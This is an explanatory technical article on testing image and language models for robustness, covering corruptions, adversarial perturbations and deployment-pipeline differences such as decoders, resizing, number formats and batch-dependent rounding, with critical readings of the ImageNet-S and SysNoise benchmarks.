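# Deployment-pipeline noise, natural corruptions and adversarial perturbations as tests of model robustness

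## What a robustness test changes, and where the change enters

A robustness test measures how often a trained machine-learning model keeps giving the right answer when its conditions of use change. The tester runs the model on inputs with known answers, changes one thing, runs it again and compares the two sets of answers. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay the same throughout.

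Researchers have mostly studied three kinds of change to image models' inputs or the systems that run them. A natural corruption degrades the image through causes unrelated to the model, such as blur, fog or sensor noise, and testers usually simulate it. An adversarial perturbation is an alteration, often too small to notice, that someone computes to make a particular model fail. Pipeline noise comes from the software and hardware around the model, as when a phone decodes the same image file with a different library or a server runs the same network in a lower-precision number format. Papers also call it system noise, systematic noise, SysNoise or infrastructure drift. Any of these changes can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the wrong answer looks the same whatever the cause, so it helps to know where in the system each acts.

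### From a stored file to an answer

Most of the image work uses ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million photographs that people sorted by hand into more than 20,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that grew out of it, which used 1,000 categories. According to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the contest data comprised 1.3 million training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures and 100,000 test pictures whose labels the organisers withheld. Researchers therefore usually report results on the validation pictures, and the main robustness datasets are altered copies of those.

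The usual score is accuracy, the share of pictures for which the model's top answer matches the label. On 50,000 pictures, one percentage point is 500 pictures. The contest used a looser measure, which counted a model as correct if the true label was among its five guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error on that measure fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017. The organisers then retired the classification track.

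Before a model can label a photograph stored as a JPEG, a program has to decode the file into pixel values. The encoder that wrote the file converted the colours into a brightness channel and two colour channels, cut each channel into 8-by-8 blocks, described each block as a sum of cosine patterns, rounded the strength of each pattern and compressed the rounded numbers. A decoder reverses these steps, except for the rounding, which it cannot undo, and returns a grid of red, green and blue values between 0 and 255. The JPEG standard sets a tolerance for decoders rather than an exact result, so two conforming decoders can return slightly different pixels.

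Resizing comes next, because most image networks take input of one fixed size. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, follow the common practice of scaling each test picture to 256 by 256 pixels and cutting out the central 224 by 224. The new pixel positions fall between the old ones, so an interpolation rule fills in their values. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the closest original pixel, while the bilinear rule takes a distance-weighted average of the four original pixels around the new position. The program then normalises the values by shifting and scaling them to the range used in training.

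The network turns the resulting 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 × 3) into one score per category. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the picture, layer after layer. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and repeatedly updates its description of each patch with a weighted mix of all the others.

The last step converts the scores into an answer. A classifier usually applies the softmax function, which makes the scores positive and sum to one, and returns the category with the highest score. A detector also has to locate objects, so it calculates box corners from the raw output, rounds them to whole pixels and discards any box that overlaps one with a higher confidence score.

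### Where each change acts

*SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of differences between training and deployment systems, groups these steps into pre-processing, model inference and post-processing. As a formula, the system is

output = post(model(pre(x)))

Here x is the stored picture, pre decodes, resizes and normalises it, and post converts scores into a label or a box. A configuration is one choice of settings for all three parts. Testers fix one configuration as the reference pipeline and compare everything else against it.

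| Condition | What runs |
|---|---|
| Reference | post(model(pre(x))) |
| Natural corruption c | post(model(pre(c(x)))) |
| Adversarial perturbation d | post(model(pre(x + d))) |
| Pipeline noise | post′(model′(pre′(x))), where at least one part differs from the reference |

The perturbation d is an array of small numbers, one for each pixel value. The attacker chooses d for this particular model, within a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the network. Most experimenters add d after resizing, to the array that enters the network, so post(model(pre(x) + d)) is closer to what they run.

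Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote corruption and attack side by side. With f for the whole classifier and y for the true label, they define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions c:

E over c of P(f(c(x)) = y)

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over all perturbations δ (their symbol for d) whose size stays under a budget b:

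min over ‖δ‖ < b of P(f(x + δ) = y)

As written, the second formula applies a single δ to the whole test set. In practice, attackers usually compute a separate δ for each image, which degrades the model's performance more.

A tester can measure pipeline noise by running the existing decoders, resize routines and number formats one by one, without choosing a distribution of weather or a perturbation budget. *SysNoise* reports the mean and largest accuracy drop over the decoders and resize routines it covers. An accuracy drop is accuracy under the reference condition minus accuracy under the changed one, in percentage points. Two runs can reach the same accuracy and still give different answers for individual pictures. A flip is a picture whose answer changes between two conditions, and a correctness flip is one whose answer changes between right and wrong.

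How a change is classified depends on what counts as the input x. Resaving a photograph at a lower JPEG quality changes the file, so it is a corruption, and JPEG compression is one of the fifteen types that Hendrycks and Dietterich simulate. Opening an untouched file with another decoder is pipeline noise. Camera processing is harder to classify. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) converted raw sensor data from two phones into pictures with two different programs, as a stand-in for the image processors inside phones. About 14% of the photographs got a right label in one version and a wrong label in the other. This is a large amount of pipeline noise if x is the raw sensor data, but a change to the input itself if x is the file that the phone saves, which is where most benchmarks start.

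### Why unchanged weights can give changed scores

A different decoder can change a model's score because it gives the network different pixels. Even with the same weights and the same pixels, scores can differ because of rounding. Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent, and the processor rounds the result of each operation to fit. The order in which numbers are added can therefore affect their sum.

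*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the order of addition can change a sum in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models. Its example adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Just above 1, bfloat16 can only represent numbers in steps of about 0.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1.0 first, the result rounds back to 1.0, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added. In the 32-bit format both orders give the same result. A network performs a vast number of such sums, and different processors and software libraries order them differently.

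Quantization adds a coarser sort of rounding. Engineers convert the weights, and often the intermediate results, into a smaller format such as 8-bit integers, which have only 256 levels, to save memory and time. Strictly speaking this alters the weights. But nobody has retrained the model, and *SysNoise* accordingly counts the number format among the deployment differences. (The rounding step inside JPEG is also called quantization. It has nothing to do with the network.)

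Whether a small shift matters depends on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two categories tie for the highest score. A corruption, an attack or a different decoder moves the input, while a different number format slightly moves the boundary instead. The label changes only if the input ends up on the other side of the boundary, so the pictures at risk from small changes are those close to it. The phone photographs fit this pattern. Cidon and colleagues found that for most pictures with conflicting labels, the model's confidence was low, and about the same whether it was right or wrong. They also found a noticeable group of exceptions, in which confidence was very high with one phone and low with another.

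### A short chronology

The study of attacks came first. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would give a picture a chosen wrong label, succeeded on every sample they tried, and named the results adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster method, which made it practical to train on such pictures, a defence called adversarial training. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, a corrupted copy of the ImageNet validation pictures. Cidon and colleagues compared phones in 2020, and a year later Wang and colleagues released ImageNet-S, which varies only the decoder and the resize routine. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, then ran the same models under adversarial, natural and system noise,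 an early mixed benchmark. In 2023 *SysNoise* extended the tests to number formats, object detection, segmentation and a family of language models. Since 2025 much of the work has concerned the software that serves language models. There x is a text prompt, pre splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the program picks one token at a time and feeds it back in, so a single changed token alters the input to every later step. Yuan and colleagues varied the type and number of graphics processors and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, changed only the serving engine and saw benchmark scores move by up to 16.6 points. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) similarly compares five backends, though one, Ollama, loads its own version of the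 weights. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt got a different answer from the 58th token onward when the server processed eight copies of it together. Batches of 32 and 128 copies reproduced the original answer, so the experiment shows that such a change can happen but not how often.

### One photograph through all three changes

Cidon and colleagues fixed a Samsung Galaxy S10 in front of a picture of a water bottle and took two photographs about a second apart without touching the phone. MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network for phones, labelled one photograph "water bottle" and the other "bubble". Let x be the file it labelled correctly, and suppose its scores for x are 0.41 for "water bottle" and 0.40 for "bubble". These scores are invented, but a near-tie is typical of such cases.

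In the other photograph, a natural change, random sensor noise, was enough to change the label even though the scene looked the same. A benchmark would apply a stronger and more repeatable change. It might add motion blur at five levels of severity, save the blurred pictures and give the same files to every model under test. At the mildest level, a person would still recognise the bottle at once, but MobileNetV2, with a margin of 0.01, might mislabel it.

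An attacker uses the network itself to choose the change. With access to the weights, the attacker can calculate whether raising or lowering each of the 150,528 pixel values makes "water bottle" less likely, then move every value one step in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues changed another network's label for an ImageNet picture with steps of one level out of 256, the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store. The resulting d is computed for this bottle image and this network, but it may well fool a second network too, since Szegedy and colleagues found that a fairly large share of their examples also fooled other networks.

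A test for pipeline noise leaves the file unchanged and copies it to another phone. Wang and colleagues report that such swaps change any pixel by at most one level. That is plausible for different decoders, but hardly for two different interpolation rules. The change is as large as the attacker's step but is not chosen to cause an error, though it could still change the prediction when the margin is 0.01. The other phone might instead decode the file identically but run the network in 8-bit integers, which would change only the scores.

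Cidon and colleagues had to tell these two possibilities apart when they sent identical JPEG files to five phones and found contradictory labels for 0.64% of them. They compared checksums of the decoded pictures. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones had produced different pixels from the Samsung, Google and Sony phones. When they repeated the test with PNG files, which don't use JPEG's lossy compression, the contradictions disappeared.

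## How pipeline noise arises in image systems

### Decoding a JPEG

The PNG files removed the contradictions between the phones because PNG compression is lossless, so every correct decoder returns the same pixels. A JPEG decoder has to do arithmetic with fractions, and programs do it in different ways. According to Wang and colleagues, most of the computing goes into turning the stored pattern strengths back into pixels, with the inverse discrete cosine transform. For an 8-by-8 block the formula is

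f[m, n] = Σₖ Σₗ α(k) α(l) F(k, l) cos[(2m + 1)πk/16] cos[(2n + 1)πl/16]

Both sums run from 0 to 7. F(k, l) is the strength of the cosine pattern with frequencies k and l, and f[m, n] is the pixel at position m, n. α is √(1/8) for frequency zero and 1/2 for the others.

Computing the formula directly takes a sum of 64 terms for each of the 64 pixels. Fast versions rearrange the sums so that pixels share intermediate results, and some give up a little exactness for speed. The resulting errors are far smaller than one brightness level, but they can still change a pixel because the decoder then rounds to whole levels. For example, if F(0, 0) = 4 and every other strength in the block is zero, each pixel's exact value is 4 × 1/8 = 0.5 above the mid-grey level of 128. That value, 128.5, is on a rounding boundary, so a tiny error determines whether all 64 pixels become 128 or 129.

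Users rarely choose between the fast and accurate transforms. According to *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019), TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, defaulted to the fast one on some systems and the accurate one on others. Pillow, a widely used Python imaging library, used the accurate one by default. The same TensorFlow script could therefore feed a network different pixels on two machines.

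### Resizing under the same method name

Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, divides resizing into four phases. The program projects each new pixel onto a position in the old picture, collects the old pixels around that position, weights them by distance and adds them up. If the new row has s times as many pixels as the old one, new pixel n lands at

G[n] = n/s + ½(1/s − 1)

Interpolation methods differ in how they weight pixels. Bilinear interpolation works both horizontally and vertically, giving the pixel before the sampling position a weight of 1 − t and the pixel after it a weight of t, where t is the fractional part of the position. Bicubic interpolation fits a cubic surface to sixteen pixels.

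Even the nearest-neighbour rule does not fully determine the resized image. Wang and colleagues shrank an artificial 6-by-6 pattern of black and white pixels to 3 by 3. Pillow returned an entirely black picture, and OpenCV, a common computer-vision library, returned an entirely white one. At half size, G[n] = 2n + ½ falls exactly between two original pixels, and the libraries break the tie in opposite directions. The effect is much milder in photographs, where pixels rarely alternate so regularly.

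The difference that matters more in practice is how many old pixels contribute to each new one when an image shrinks. If a long row is reduced to a quarter of its length, new pixel 10 lands at position 41.5, and plain bilinear interpolation averages old pixels 41 and 42. New pixel 11 lands at 45.5 and averages 45 and 46. Pixels 43 and 44 are not used, so a white line one pixel wide at position 43 vanishes, while the same line at 42 would become a mid-grey pixel. This loss and distortion of fine detail is called aliasing. The standard remedy widens the weighting curve by the shrinking factor, so that each new pixel uses eight old ones in the row instead of two. The white line at 43, with a value of 255, then contributes about 40 and 24 to two neighbouring pixels.

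In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) found that Pillow stretched the interpolation curve when shrinking images, but that OpenCV and the machine-learning frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch did not by default. They shrank photographs of faces from 1,024 to 299 pixels a side and measured the differences with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a network extracts from two sets of pictures and is zero for identical sets. The distance between Pillow's bicubic and bilinear versions was 0.64. Between Pillow's bicubic and PyTorch's bilinear versions it was 4.36, so the choice of library mattered more than the choice between the two methods. For comparison, published image generators for these faces typically differ by less than 1. The paper also describes a security problem in which someone hides a second picture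 in a large one so that it appears only after careless shrinking.

Libraries have since added options for anti-aliasing, but they still resize images differently. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), a speed comparison of image-loading software, had to turn off anti-aliasing in TorchVision and DALI to make their bilinear resizing comparable with the rest. Pillow and JAX widen the interpolation curve when shrinking an image, as PyTorch does when its anti-aliasing option is on, while OpenCV's bicubic resizing keeps the curve at a fixed width.

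The number of resizing steps also matters, since halving a picture twice generally gives different pixels from quartering it once, even within one library. Shocher reduced 50 image crops from 2,047 to 255 pixels, either directly or in two to five steps, and a classifier's top label for some crops changed with the number of steps. An app also resizes in more than one step if it makes a thumbnail and then resizes the thumbnail for the network. The experiment measured changes in predictions, so it doesn't show whether one number of steps gives more accurate predictions than another.

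### Colour conversion

Many hardware decoders deliver pictures in YUV, a format with one brightness channel (Y) and two colour channels (U and V). *SysNoise* gives the example of Huawei's Ascend 310 chip, which uses a YUV format called NV12. NV12 stores a brightness value for every pixel but only one pair of colour values for each 2-by-2 block, so it takes 12 bits per pixel instead of 24. Before the network can use the picture, a program has to fill in the missing colour values, again using an interpolation rule, and convert the result to red, green and blue.

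The conversion loses information even at full colour resolution, because it rounds in both directions. Under the television standard that *SysNoise* uses, the brightness channel is

Y = round(0.256788 R + 0.504129 G + 0.097906 B) + 16

and the way back to red is

R = round(1.164383 (Y − 16) + 1.596027 (V − 128))

with similar formulas for the other channels. A pixel with the values (100, 150, 200) comes back as (99, 151, 199). Some programs avoid decimals. They compute 298 (Y − 16) + 409 (V − 128) + 128, divide by 256 and round down, which is nearly the same function. For a grey pixel of level 153, Y is 147 and V is 128. The decimal formula returns 153 and the integer shortcut 152.

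### Inside the network

With identical pixels at the input, two implementations of one network can still compute different things. Many convolutional networks shrink their internal grids with max-pooling, which slides a small window over the grid and keeps the largest value at each stop. The output size follows from the grid width W, the window size K, the padding P added at each edge, and the stride S, the distance between stops:

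O = ⌊(W − K + 2P)/S⌋ + 1

ResNet, a widely used family of convolutional networks, pools a grid of width 112 with a window of 3, padding of 1 and stride of 2. The formula for the output width gives (112 + 2 × 1 − 3)/2 + 1 = 56.5, which becomes 56 if the software rounds down and 57 if it rounds up ("ceiling mode"). If a network trained with rounding down is deployed with rounding up, the extra row and column persist through the later layers, whose grids become 29, 15 and 8 wide instead of 28, 14 and 7. ResNet then averages over the whole final grid, which has 64 positions instead of the 49 it had in training.

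Networks that locate objects or outline regions also enlarge their internal feature maps to combine coarse and fine information. They fill in the new positions using nearest-neighbour or bilinear interpolation, and some deployment hardware supports a different method from the one used in training.

Number formats cause the rounding described earlier for addition, and they also limit how precisely a program can store each value. A 32-bit floating-point number has 23 bits for its fraction, a 16-bit one in the FP16 format only 10. The 8-bit integer format, INT8, needs a scale s and an offset z, and stores x as

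q = clip(round(x/s) + z, −128, 127)

The network then works with s(q − z) in place of x. The scale s has to cover the range of all the numbers that share it. If they lie between −1 and 1, s can be 1/127, and 0.3 becomes 0.299. If one of them is 10, s must be ten times as large to avoid cutting it off, and 0.3 becomes 0.315.

### From raw output to boxes

A detector predicts the centre and size of each box, and a program calculates the corners. For the right edge it takes

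x₂ = centre + width/2 − offset

where the offset is 0 or 1. With an offset of 1, x₂ is the last pixel inside the box, so a 10-pixel-wide box that starts at 30 ends at 39. With 0, it is the boundary line at 40. Software that mixes the two conventions makes every box one pixel too small or too large in each direction. A perfect 10-by-10 box cut down to 9 by 9 overlaps the true one by 81%, a 100-by-100 box by 98%. The usual detection score on COCO, a standard collection of photographs with labelled objects, demands overlaps of up to 95% in its strictest part, so the slip mainly costs small objects.

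The next step discards boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one, so the order of nearly tied candidates can change which boxes it keeps. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (Li, 2025) describes a detector whose raw outputs on the main processor and the graphics processor agreed to within 0.00001, but the candidates came out in a different order and the program kept different boxes. Sorting ties by the boxes' coordinates removed the disagreement.

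Li also ran 672 comparisons of raw outputs between processors and compiled versions of 19 models, and 484 agreed within tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.000001, 48 of 168 checks failed, and at 0.001, 44 still failed, so only four failures were clearly caused by very small differences. These figures don't support the paper's explanation that most failures came from fine numerical differences at the tightest tolerance. The published code also counts a crash as a failure.

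### Two benchmarks

The first systematic measurements of these effects came from ImageNet-S and *SysNoise*. For ImageNet-S, Wang and colleagues prepared the ImageNet validation images with three decoders (Pillow, OpenCV and the video tool FFmpeg) and six resize routines (nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic from both Pillow and OpenCV). They saved the results as arrays of numbers because saving them as JPEGs would have added another round of compression and decoding. They tested 13 pretrained networks and reported the mean and standard deviation of each network's accuracy across the settings.

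The means for resizing are wrong. ResNet-18 scores between 68.842% and 70.396% with the six routines, but the table gives their mean as 59.728%. The six values add up to 418.09, so the mean should be 69.68. Dividing by seven instead gives 59.73. The means in the other rows are too low by the same factor, so a spreadsheet probably counted an empty cell. The standard deviation for ResNet-18 is correct for six values. In the decoder columns, the mean for RegNetX-400M is given as 57.780, though all three values are close to 70.78. The accuracies for individual settings look sound, and the conclusions have to be based on those.

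The choice of resize routine or decoder has a modest effect. The best and worst resize routines differ by 1.3 points for ResNet-50 and 2.0 points for the smallest MobileNetV2, and nearest-neighbour is always the worst. The decoders Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg differ by less than 0.05 points for every network.

*SysNoise* covers more of the pipeline and more models: 26 classifiers, five detectors and three segmentation networks, which assign a category to every pixel. It tests four decoders, up to 11 resize routines, a colour round trip, both pooling conventions, two interpolation rules inside the network, FP16 and INT8, and both box conventions. Each test changes one setting from the training configuration, except the last, which combines the changes. The table below gives the performance losses for ResNet-50 and for Faster R-CNN, a detector built on it. Detection losses are in points of mean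 average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that rewards both correct labels and well-placed boxes.

| Setting changed | ResNet-50, accuracy drop | Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, mAP drop |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder, mean | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Resize, mean | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| Resize, maximum | 1.69 | 3.15 |
| Colour round trip | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| FP16 | 0.00 | not reported |
| INT8 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Pooling size | 1.24 | 3.14 |
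| Interpolation in the network | not applicable | 1.66 |
| Box convention | not applicable | 2.39 |
| All combined | 3.95 | 10.67 |

The combined figures are meant as a worst case, since a deployed system would lose 10.67 points only if every setting were wrong at once.

Apart from the decoder row, discussed below, the large losses come from settings that change which function the software computes, while rounding causes only small losses. Faster R-CNN loses 3.14 points when its pooling layer produces a grid of the wrong size, and 0.10 when the whole network runs in 8-bit integers. The segmentation model DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50 loses 4.02 points of its overlap score from the pooling convention and 0.01 from 8-bit integers. An engineer who notices a wrong convention can often correct it, though *SysNoise* points out that some hardware vendors support only one convention or hide these steps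 in closed software. Rounding differences are harder to remove, but on this evidence they affect average accuracy less.

There are exceptions. ViT-Base, the largest vision transformer in the test, loses 1.12 points under INT8. The six transformers lose between 0.46 and 1.21 points from the colour round trip, while no convolutional network loses more than 0.26. MCUNet, a network small enough for a microcontroller, loses 9.31 points with the worst resize routine, which accounts for nearly all of its 9.97-point combined loss. *SysNoise* concludes that larger models within a family tend to be more robust. That holds for decoding and resizing in most families, but ResNet-101 loses more than ResNet-50 under INT8 (0.69 against 0.06) and in the combined test (4.50 against 3.95).

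Repeating the tests on ResNet-18 changed its accuracy by less than 0.0001 percentage points. One image out of 50,000 accounts for 0.002 points, so the measurements are repeatable for a given network. However, the tables don't report how much accuracy varies across separately trained copies of the same architecture, so it is risky to conclude much from small differences between architectures.

### Does the decoder column measure decoding?

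Changing the decoder lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.98 points in *SysNoise*, whereas three decoders give nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-S. The difference is due to DALI, an NVIDIA library that loads images on the graphics processor. On ImageNet-S, ResNet-50 reaches 78.140% with DALI and 77.380% to 77.408% with the other three decoders. Wang and colleagues list DALI in a separate column and leave it out of their averages. *SysNoise* uses DALI as the reference for its classifiers. Its mean and maximum decoder drops for ResNet-50 are both 0.98 points, as one would expect if the alternatives agree with one another and only DALI differs.

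The two papers seem to share some measurements. In ImageNet-S, the four MobileNetV2 networks score 64.938, 70.260, 73.120 and 75.844 with DALI, and *SysNoise* gives the same numbers, rounded to two decimals, as their reference accuracies. For the smallest network, the other three decoders average 62.960 in ImageNet-S. That is 1.98 below the DALI score, which matches the decoder drop reported in *SysNoise*.

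The papers describe the DALI condition differently. Wang and colleagues say they kept Pillow's bilinear resizing while varying the decoder. *SysNoise* reports that DALI did the decoding, resizing and colour handling for the paper's classifiers. If the papers' matching numbers come from one set of runs, the "decoder" drop probably also includes the effect of changing the resize routine.

The resize results support the same conclusion. Replacing only Pillow's bilinear resizing with OpenCV's raises ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.720% to 70.396%, which closes 59% of the gap to DALI. For ResNet-50, the same swap closes 81%. All 13 networks score highest with OpenCV's bilinear routine, although Wang and colleagues write that these networks were trained with Pillow's. A ResNet-50 that they trained themselves with Pillow's bilinear resizing scored higher with Pillow's (76.572%) than with OpenCV's (75.346%),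 so whoever trained the 13 networks probably used a routine closer to OpenCV's.

*SysNoise* trained its detectors with Pillow, and changing the decoder lowers their scores by at most 0.04 points, even though its list of decoders includes DALI. Detection may be less sensitive to decoding, which is the paper's explanation, but a reference that no longer bundles DALI's resizing with its decoding would produce the same result.

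Decoding alone therefore probably lowers accuracy by far less than a point in these tests, though one result doesn't fit. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained networks with individual decoders and with a random mixture of them. A ResNet-50 trained on Pillow's output scored 76.430% with Pillow, 76.426% with OpenCV and only 75.310% with FFmpeg, whereas in the main table FFmpeg agrees with the other two. FFmpeg may have run with different colour settings in the two experiments, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. *SysNoise* reprints these figures, but its appendix also gives 75.310 as the score with a learned neural decoder, so at least one label is suspect.

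### Phones, converted models and an ultrasound probe

Devices in use differ in many ways at once, whereas benchmarks change one setting at a time on stored files. Cidon and colleagues mounted five phones in front of a screen in a darkened room and photographed 1,537 images of bottles, purses and backpacks. MobileNetV2's accuracy was between 59% and 64% depending on the phone. Yet it labeled 14% to 17% of the images correctly from at least one phone's photograph and incorrectly from another's. This share would rise with more phones, because a single disagreement is enough for an image to count.

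Most of that divergence comes from differences in the phones' lenses, sensors, image processing and compression, so it is not pipeline noise in the narrow sense. When Cidon and colleagues saved the same raw photographs as JPEGs of quality 100, 85 and 50, accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 54.5%, but 7.6% of the images got conflicting labels. Across four file formats, the figure was 9.66%. Converting raw photographs from two phones with one program, which bypassed the phones' own processing, reduced the number of conflicts by only 11.5%. The test with identical stored files, which produced the 0.64% mentioned earlier, comes closest to what ImageNet-S and *SysNoise* measure. All of that 0.64% came from JPEG decoding, so the five different processors caused no detectable conflicts of their own in this experiment.

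Moving a model between software frameworks can do far more damage. Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, in *Assessing Robustness of Image Recognition Models to Changes in the Computational Environment* (2022), converted image classifiers from PyTorch and TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite, a version of TensorFlow for phones. Conversion from PyTorch went through two intermediate formats. For ResNet-101, 37% of the labels on 5,500 pictures changed. In the same study, compiling the models at three levels of optimisation changed no labels, even though the highest level allows the compiler to break the rules for floating-point arithmetic.

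Louloudakis and colleagues attribute the changed labels to differences in how frameworks implement their operations. But if relaxed arithmetic changes nothing, rounding is unlikely to have caused a 37% change in labels. A faulty conversion or mismatched preprocessing is more plausible, since either would make the network compute something it was not trained for. Louloudakis and colleagues also found up to 57% disagreement between a converted model and TensorFlow's official Lite version, but the official model may well have different weights, so this figure is weak evidence about conversion.

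Preprocessing can cause large errors in medical measurements. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) applied a network trained on hospital ultrasound images to pictures from a $1,350 handheld probe. The network's average error on hospital images was 2.34 mm. It expects pictures 1.5 times as wide as they are high, but the probe's frames are taller than they are wide. Resizing them directly to the expected shape squashed the heads, and the average error on 18 patients was 49.45 mm. Scaling both directions equally and filling the rest of the frame with black reduced the error to 16.59 mm. A two-pass method, which locates the head and then crops a window of the right shape around it, reduced it to 16.12 mm.

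All three conditions used the same weights and source pictures, so the difference is entirely pipeline noise, though it comes from a mismatch of shape rather than a subtle disagreement between libraries. Direct resizing made the network underestimate the size of every head. It also made the results vary much more between training runs. Across five separately trained copies, the standard deviation of the average error was 12.03 mm, against 0.57 mm with equal scaling.

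Gao and colleagues attribute about a third of the total degradation to preprocessing, but the share is larger by their own figures. With direct resizing, the error on handheld pictures is 47.1 mm higher than on hospital images, and the two-pass method removes 33.3 mm of that, or about 70%. Not all of the remaining error comes from the network, because the reference was a separate scan on hospital equipment, and even manual tracings of the handheld pictures differed from it by 10.44 mm on average. The hospital benchmark's pictures already have the shape the network expects, so direct resizing and equal scaling are the same operation on them, and the resizing problem could not have appeared there.

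## How pipeline noise arises in language and vision-language models

The software that serves a chatbot determines many things that the model's weights do not, such as how to wrap the user's text in a template and how to divide the work among graphics processors (GPUs). Researchers usually study this software with greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token and so removes deliberate randomness. Even then, the same weights often produce different text from the same prompt, partly because of rounding and partly because some serving programs alter the prompt or the scores without the user's knowledge.

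### Why the same sum comes out differently

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues give the example of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. Adding from left to right cancels the first two numbers and leaves 0.2, which bfloat16 stores as 0.20020. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 first gives a number slightly above 0.3, which the processor has to round, and subtracting 0.1 then leaves 0.20117. In the 32-bit format, the two results still differ, but only by about 0.000000015.

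Each of a language model's scores depends on sums of thousands of products. A GPU splits such a sum into pieces, adds up the pieces on many cores at once and then combines the subtotals. According to the passages that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), answers vary mainly because the load on the server varies, and with it the batch size. A common explanation is instead that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, but according to the same passages, a typical pass through a language model usually contains no additions whose order depends on which core finishes first.

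Batch size matters because it affects how kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, divide the work. With fifty prompts to process, a kernel can assign whole sums to each core. With a single prompt, it may have to split each sum among several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of addition. A user who sends the same prompt twice can therefore get different answers if the server batches one copy with more requests from other users.

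Other settings have the same effect. GPU types differ in their number of cores and often need different kernels. Spreading a model over four GPUs instead of two increases the number of subtotals to combine from two to four. Prefix caching stores the intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way, so the kernel has less text to process.

Wu and Xu (2026) measured several of these effects separately in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*. They gave 500 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, and compared its scores for the first token of each answer. For each question, they recorded the largest change in any of the 152,064 scores.

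| Setting changed | Largest score change, average | Questions with a different first token |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit to FP16 | 0.033 | 0.6% |
| 32-bit to bfloat16 | 0.257 | 1.8% |
| Engine (Hugging Face to vLLM), in bfloat16 | 0.277 | 1.0% |
| Batch of 1 to batch of 50, in bfloat16 | 0.278 | 1.0% |
| bfloat16 to 8-bit weights | 0.991 | 3.6% |
| Attention routine, in 32-bit | 0.00006 | 0% |
| Attention routine, in bfloat16 | 2.082 | 8.0% |

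Bfloat16 has three fewer fraction bits than FP16, so its rounding errors should be 2³ = 8 times as large. The measured ratio is 7.8. Changing the engine or batch size in bfloat16 moves the scores about as much as switching to bfloat16 did. This would be expected if each new order of addition produces new rounding errors of the same size.

The last two rows compare two ways of computing attention, the weighted mixing of information between tokens. The textbook routine rounds all the attention weights to the working format before using them, while the "fused" routines in most serving engines keep them in 32 bits. The choice of routine makes almost no difference in 32-bit arithmetic, but in bfloat16 it changes more first tokens than any other setting in the table.

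### From a near-tie to a different answer

A change in the scores matters only if it puts another token in front. Wu and Xu prove a simple condition under which this cannot happen. Let γ be the leading token's margin over the runner-up, and εᵥ the change in the score of token v. The leader stays the same if

max εᵥ − min εᵥ < γ

Another token can replace the top-scoring one only if it gains at least the lead, γ, and the most one token can gain on another is the difference between the largest and smallest score changes. If no score moves by more than 0.25 in either direction, for example, any lead above 0.5 is safe. The median lead in the experiment was 2.31. With FP16 or bfloat16 and fused attention, tokens changed only on questions with a lead below 0.25, which made up 39 of the 500.

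Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran questions alongside varying sets of other prompts on a single GPU and found a matching pattern in the token probabilities. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. This follows from softmax, since a small change δ in one token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 and about 0.01δ at p = 0.99. The four models shifted by similar amounts, so Fu and colleagues suggest that a model looks more stable on a benchmark when it more often gives one token a probability near 1 or when its answers are shorter.

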